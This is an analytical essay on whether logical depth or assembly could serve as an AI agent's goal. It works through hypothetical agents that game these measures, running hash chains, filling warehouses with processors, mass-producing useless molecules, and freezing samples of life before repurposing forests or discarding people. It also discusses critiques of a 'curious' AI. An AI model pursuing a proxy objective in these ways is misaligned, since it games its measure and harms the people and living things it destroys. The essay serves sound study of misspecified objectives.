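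A preference for depth can satisfy the axioms, but so can a preference for deep objects on weekdays and shallow ones on Sundays, provided that the day is part of each outcome. Showing that a preference is reasonable as well as coherent requires explaining why its object is worth wanting. Someone who treasures Lincoln's pen can explain that Lincoln used it to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, but an agent that prefers string A to string B can say only that A is deeper at s = 20. The agent also needs a reason for choosing 20 rather than 100, which the definition of depth doesn't provide.

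## What would an agent that maximised depth or assembly do?

Suppose an agent has settled the arbitrary choices by measuring depth on one computer, at s = 20, and on a bounded scale so that infinite expectations don't paralyse it. It wants the world as a whole to be as deep as possible, and it has plenty of time, energy and machinery. There are easier ways for it to score well than looking after libraries, species and people, which is what Vidal and Delahaye hope such an agent would do.

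### Twelve days of hashing

One of them is a hash chain. The agent applies a hash function to a short starting text, then to each result in turn, for 10^15 rounds. This takes about twelve days at a billion rounds a second. The agent saves one 256-bit result every 250 billion rounds, which gives 4,000 results, or about a million bits. If the reference computer has the hash function built in, a program of a few hundred bits can produce the whole file. Otherwise, the program must also contain the function, which may take several thousand bits, but the program is still tiny compared with the file.

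If we count each round as one step, the file is presumably 10^15 steps deep. A faster program would have to contain some of the saved results. Each one adds 256 bits to the program and lets a serial computer skip 250 billion rounds, a four-thousandth of the work. Even at a significance level of 512,000 bits, the file would still be about half as deep as it is at s = 20. This depends on the spacing between the saved results. If the agent had saved only the last 4,000, a program could contain the first of them and compute the others almost at once, so the file would be shallow at any level much above 256 bits.

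All of this assumes that nobody can jump ahead in the chain. If each round added 7 to a number, one multiplication would replace all 10^15 rounds. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a good hash function, or proved that none exists. If someone found one, the file would have been shallow all along. Bennett makes a related assumption, that cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist. If they do, according to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, the memory needed to produce a deep object grows only as a power of the logarithm of its depth. Going from 10^15 steps to 10^30 only doubles the logarithm, so the agent would run short of time long before memory.

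The finished file is the result of hashing a short text 10^15 times, which nobody needs to know. It looks like static, and learning how the agent made it doesn't make it any more interesting. Bennett's table of planetary positions also came from a long calculation, but astronomers and sailors wanted the positions.

How the agent would expand depends on the reference computer used to measure depth. If that computer is serial, a thousand processors, each computing a chain of hashes from a different starting text, produce a thousand times as much depth as one, so the agent would fill warehouses with processors. If it is parallel, chains that run side by side count for no more than a single chain, so the agent would put its effort into one very fast processor.

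### How much of the Earth would it keep?

By the slow growth law, the agent almost certainly can't create depth without a long computation. Living things have billions of years of evolution behind them and are presumably far deeper than a file that took twelve days to produce. The agent therefore has a strong reason to preserve their depth, but a much weaker one to preserve the living things themselves.

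Bennett's pull-tab and his single DNA molecule suggest that a small sample can preserve most of the evidence of a long history. Living things also duplicate much of this evidence. Bennett estimates that two cells from opposite ends of a higher organism share at least 100 million bits of information, partly because both contain the same genome, with the same evolutionary accidents. An agent that froze one cell would lose almost no depth by destroying the other.

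A single sample preserves less of the depth if depth is measured by running time on a serial computer. Imagine a thousand islands whose wildlife evolved separately, each with a history that takes 10^20 steps to simulate. If a genome preserves the evidence of its own island's history, one genome keeps nearly all the depth on a parallel computer but only about a thousandth of it on a serial one. In the serial case, the agent would take a genome from every island. Either way, it can freeze what it takes and use the islands for something else.

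This indifference to life follows from Bennett's deliberate choice. He considered defining complexity by what a thing can do, such as grow, reproduce or adapt, but rejected this because a dead body, a book or a fossil also seems complex. That is sensible in a theory of how organisation arises, but it means that a maximiser would value a frozen forest about as much as a growing one.

The agent would keep the forest alive if it expected the forest to add more depth than anything else it could make from the same land and sunlight. Nobody knows whether the forest would add more. But when asked whether our universe is deeper than any other conceivable one, Bennett guessed that others might have "less wasted motion" and lose less of what they had already computed. Most of what happens to a leaf leaves no lasting trace, whereas every round of a hash chain affects all the later ones, so the agent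 would probably turn forests into processors if it could.

Even if living worlds turned out to be the best source of depth, the agent would be willing to exchange our Earth for another about as deep. Bennett expected life on an Earth whose accidents came from a pseudorandom program to be about as deep as ours. Such a program starts from a short seed, and 128-bit seeds would give about 3 × 10^38 possible histories. Those in which life developed for as long and as richly as it did here should be about equally deep, but they would contain different species, languages and people.

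### Maximising assembly

An agent that wants a high assembly, A, has an easier task, because it can get a high assembly index by tossing coins. The equation for A gives each object a weight of e to the power of its index, so raising the index from 15 to 30 multiplies the weight by e^15, or about 3.3 million. Suppose a factory can make a million molecules of a medicine with an index of 15 in the time it takes to make one molecule of a useless compound with an index of 30. Once there are at least two molecules of the compound, making it adds more than three times as much weight per hour as making the medicine. The agent would therefore stop making the medicine and mass-produce the compound.

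If nothing limits the size of its objects, the agent gets a higher A by making a few very large ones. Suppose it has sixty letter tiles, two of each of thirty letters, and never repeats a letter within a sign. It could make two different fifteen-letter signs, each with an index of 14, and one copy of each. Or it could make one thirty-letter sign, with an index of 29, and one copy of it. The second plan gives an A about 3.3 million times as high, whatever the signs spell. With more tiles and more letters, the agent would still make two identical signs, as long as possible.

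A also depends on what else is in the collection, because the equation divides by the total number of objects. The tray with three BANANA signs and one ORANGE sign has an assembly of about 41 under Cronin and Walker's revised equation. Burning the ORANGE sign raises this to about 55, because a unique object contributes nothing but still counts towards the total. Making a second ORANGE sign instead raises it to about 92. If the agent then burns all three BANANA signs, A rises to about 148. The manuscripts in a library of unique manuscripts would also contribute nothing while counting towards the total, so the agent would have to either copy each one or get rid of it.

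A chemical version of this would be easy to make. Bennett describes a solution of random, biologically meaningless DNA that enzymes have copied, which would have a very high A. The basic parts could be the four units of DNA, much as Cronin and Walker treat whole amino acids as the units of a protein chain. There would then be 2^1,000 possible chains of 500 units but fewer than 2^900 assembly routes with 71 joins, so a random chain of that length would almost certainly have an index above 71. Enzymes that doubled the number of copies in each round would turn one chain into about a trillion in 40 rounds.

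Cronin and Walker offer A as a way to detect life, not as a goal. A detector's response to this solution would correctly indicate life, since living things made the enzymes. But an agent that values high A for its own sake has a reason to build copying mechanisms just to raise A.

### What the formulas leave out

The agent could behave like this while understanding both definitions correctly. Depth depends on programs and their running times, while assembly depends on joins and copies. A calculation that simulates someone in agony can take the same number of steps as one in which nobody feels anything, and that difference would not affect either measure.

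Vidal and Delahaye deliberately treat happiness as a means rather than a foundation of their ethics. They argue that pleasure and pain evolved to keep complex organisms alive, and that happy people are better at building up themselves, their relationships and their surroundings. This gives an agent a reason to keep people happy only as long as people are a good source of depth, and an agent with enough processors might not need them.

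Vidal and Delahaye also consider the objection that people often prefer simple things. They reply that someone who enjoys an airport novel more than a Nobel prize-winner's book might still save the last copy of the prize-winner's book. This is a fair answer, but the same test counts against depth when the choice is between the airport novel and a hash file. The novel may well be deeper when measured from a blank start, because it contains evidence of a whole culture. But most of that evidence would survive elsewhere, and the agent can run the hash chain until the file adds more depth to the world than the novel does, at which point hardly anyone would save the file.

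Some AI safety researchers explain results like these by arguing that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short set of rules can capture them. The philosopher William Frankena listed many things that people value for their own sake, including health, friendship, knowledge, freedom and adventure. According to these researchers, leaving out even one such value could spoil the result, just as leaving one digit out of a phone number stops the call from reaching your friend. For example, an agent that respected every human value except novelty might have everyone relive the same perfect day forever.

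This doesn't prove that a short formula must be wrong. The laws of physics are short compared with the world they describe, and Vidal and Delahaye could say that their one principle accounts for the value of species, symphonies and scientific theories. A claim about what humans value also doesn't settle what is good. But depth and human values agree in a world where long histories mostly belong to living things and what they make, and an agent that can run hash chains isn't limited to such histories.

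### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

Elon Musk has made a related argument since he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as wanting to build an AI that is "just trying to understand the universe". He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is far more interesting than Mars. Logical depth, which Musk didn't mention, is a natural way to make "interesting" precise, and it presumably also ranks Earth above Mars.

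The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm them. He suggests that a curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and then study simulations that need few resources instead. It might also learn what it wanted to know about human flourishing and move on to something else.

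Alexander also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but that people would find very boring. His example is random noise, which has more information than a human being. Noise is shallow, so it is not a superstimulus for depth, but the hash file is one because it is deep and looks just like noise.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, makes a similar objection to an AI that cares about truth above all else. Happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to find truths, so such an AI would have better uses for the resources that keep them alive.

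Musk was still defending the idea in an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, where he said that a curious AI would want to protect humanity to see what it becomes, according to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*. This is a better argument than the original, because an AI can scan the people who exist now but not their future. If there is no shortcut for predicting human history, the AI can find out how it goes only by letting it happen or by simulating it in full. A full simulation might take more resources than leaving people alone, and one that used fewer might give the wrong answer.

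That would be a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them well, since an AI might learn more by interfering with them. It would also apply only if the AI wanted to know what will happen to these particular people. If it just wanted to understand how intelligent species behave in general, simulations that need little compute might be enough.

虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that Musk, in a podcast released on 1 December, suggested a different goal for AI, which is to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. This goal refers to people, unlike depth, but an agent that measured freedom by counting options could satisfy it by offering a billion nearly identical choices. Musk also wants to store copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. An agent that maximised only depth might make the same copies and conclude that it no longer needed the people.

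### Milder uses of depth

These results come from maximising a single quantity. An agent could instead value depth alongside other things, though the weight on depth would have to be very small. Suppose it maximises the number of good human lives, in millions, plus 50 × L/(L + 15), where L is the base-10 logarithm of the world's depth. If L is 40, making the world ten times deeper raises the total by about 0.24, so the agent would sacrifice up to 240,000 good lives for it. The depth term can't exceed 50, which limits how many lives the agent would give up for any further increase in depth, but the limit is still about 13.6 million. With a weight a million times smaller, a tenfold increase in depth would be worth less than one life, and depth would do little more than break ties.

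Rewarding a more useful kind of depth might also help. The 2012 essay calls a deep object "wise" if it makes many other deep objects of an interesting kind easy to compute. A table of solutions to a class of hard problems is an example, because it can be used to quickly produce many things that would otherwise take a long time. The hash file mainly makes other results in the same chain easier to find. There are many of these too, so the file fails to be wise only if they aren't interesting, and the essay gives no formula for what counts as interesting.

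Depth seems more promising as a limit on destruction. An agent could be forbidden to destroy anything deep relative to what would remain. It would be allowed to burn a spare copy of a book, because the text could be quickly recovered from the other copy, but not to burn the last one. The rule doesn't reward making new deep objects, so it would give the agent no reason to run hash chains.

The rule would still miss some losses. A list of soldiers who died in a battle is shallow relative to other records if a short, fast program that contains the names can print it. Yet if someone burns the only copy, nobody may be able to recover the names. A second rule could protect information that would otherwise be lost, but it would also protect television static unless someone decided which information mattered. Neither rule would stop the agent from burning an author's manuscript once a perfect duplicate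 existed. Because no general method can prove that an object is shallow, a cautious agent might have to keep almost everything that looked random.

Depth is safest as a guide to where to look for value. Vidal and Delahaye allow that organised complexity might help explain why an agent values certain things, without settling what it should value. Explorers could also use depth to choose what to study. Bennett asks whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot contains evidence of its past or is no different in kind from the spot of a century ago. Finding such evidence would give scientists a reason to study the spot before anyone disturbed it.

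Vidal and Delahaye complain that we can't tell from a purely human-centred ethics whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet teeming with life. Signs of great depth would be a good reason to wait and investigate. If explorers then found creatures that could suffer, that would be a much better reason than depth to leave the planet alone.
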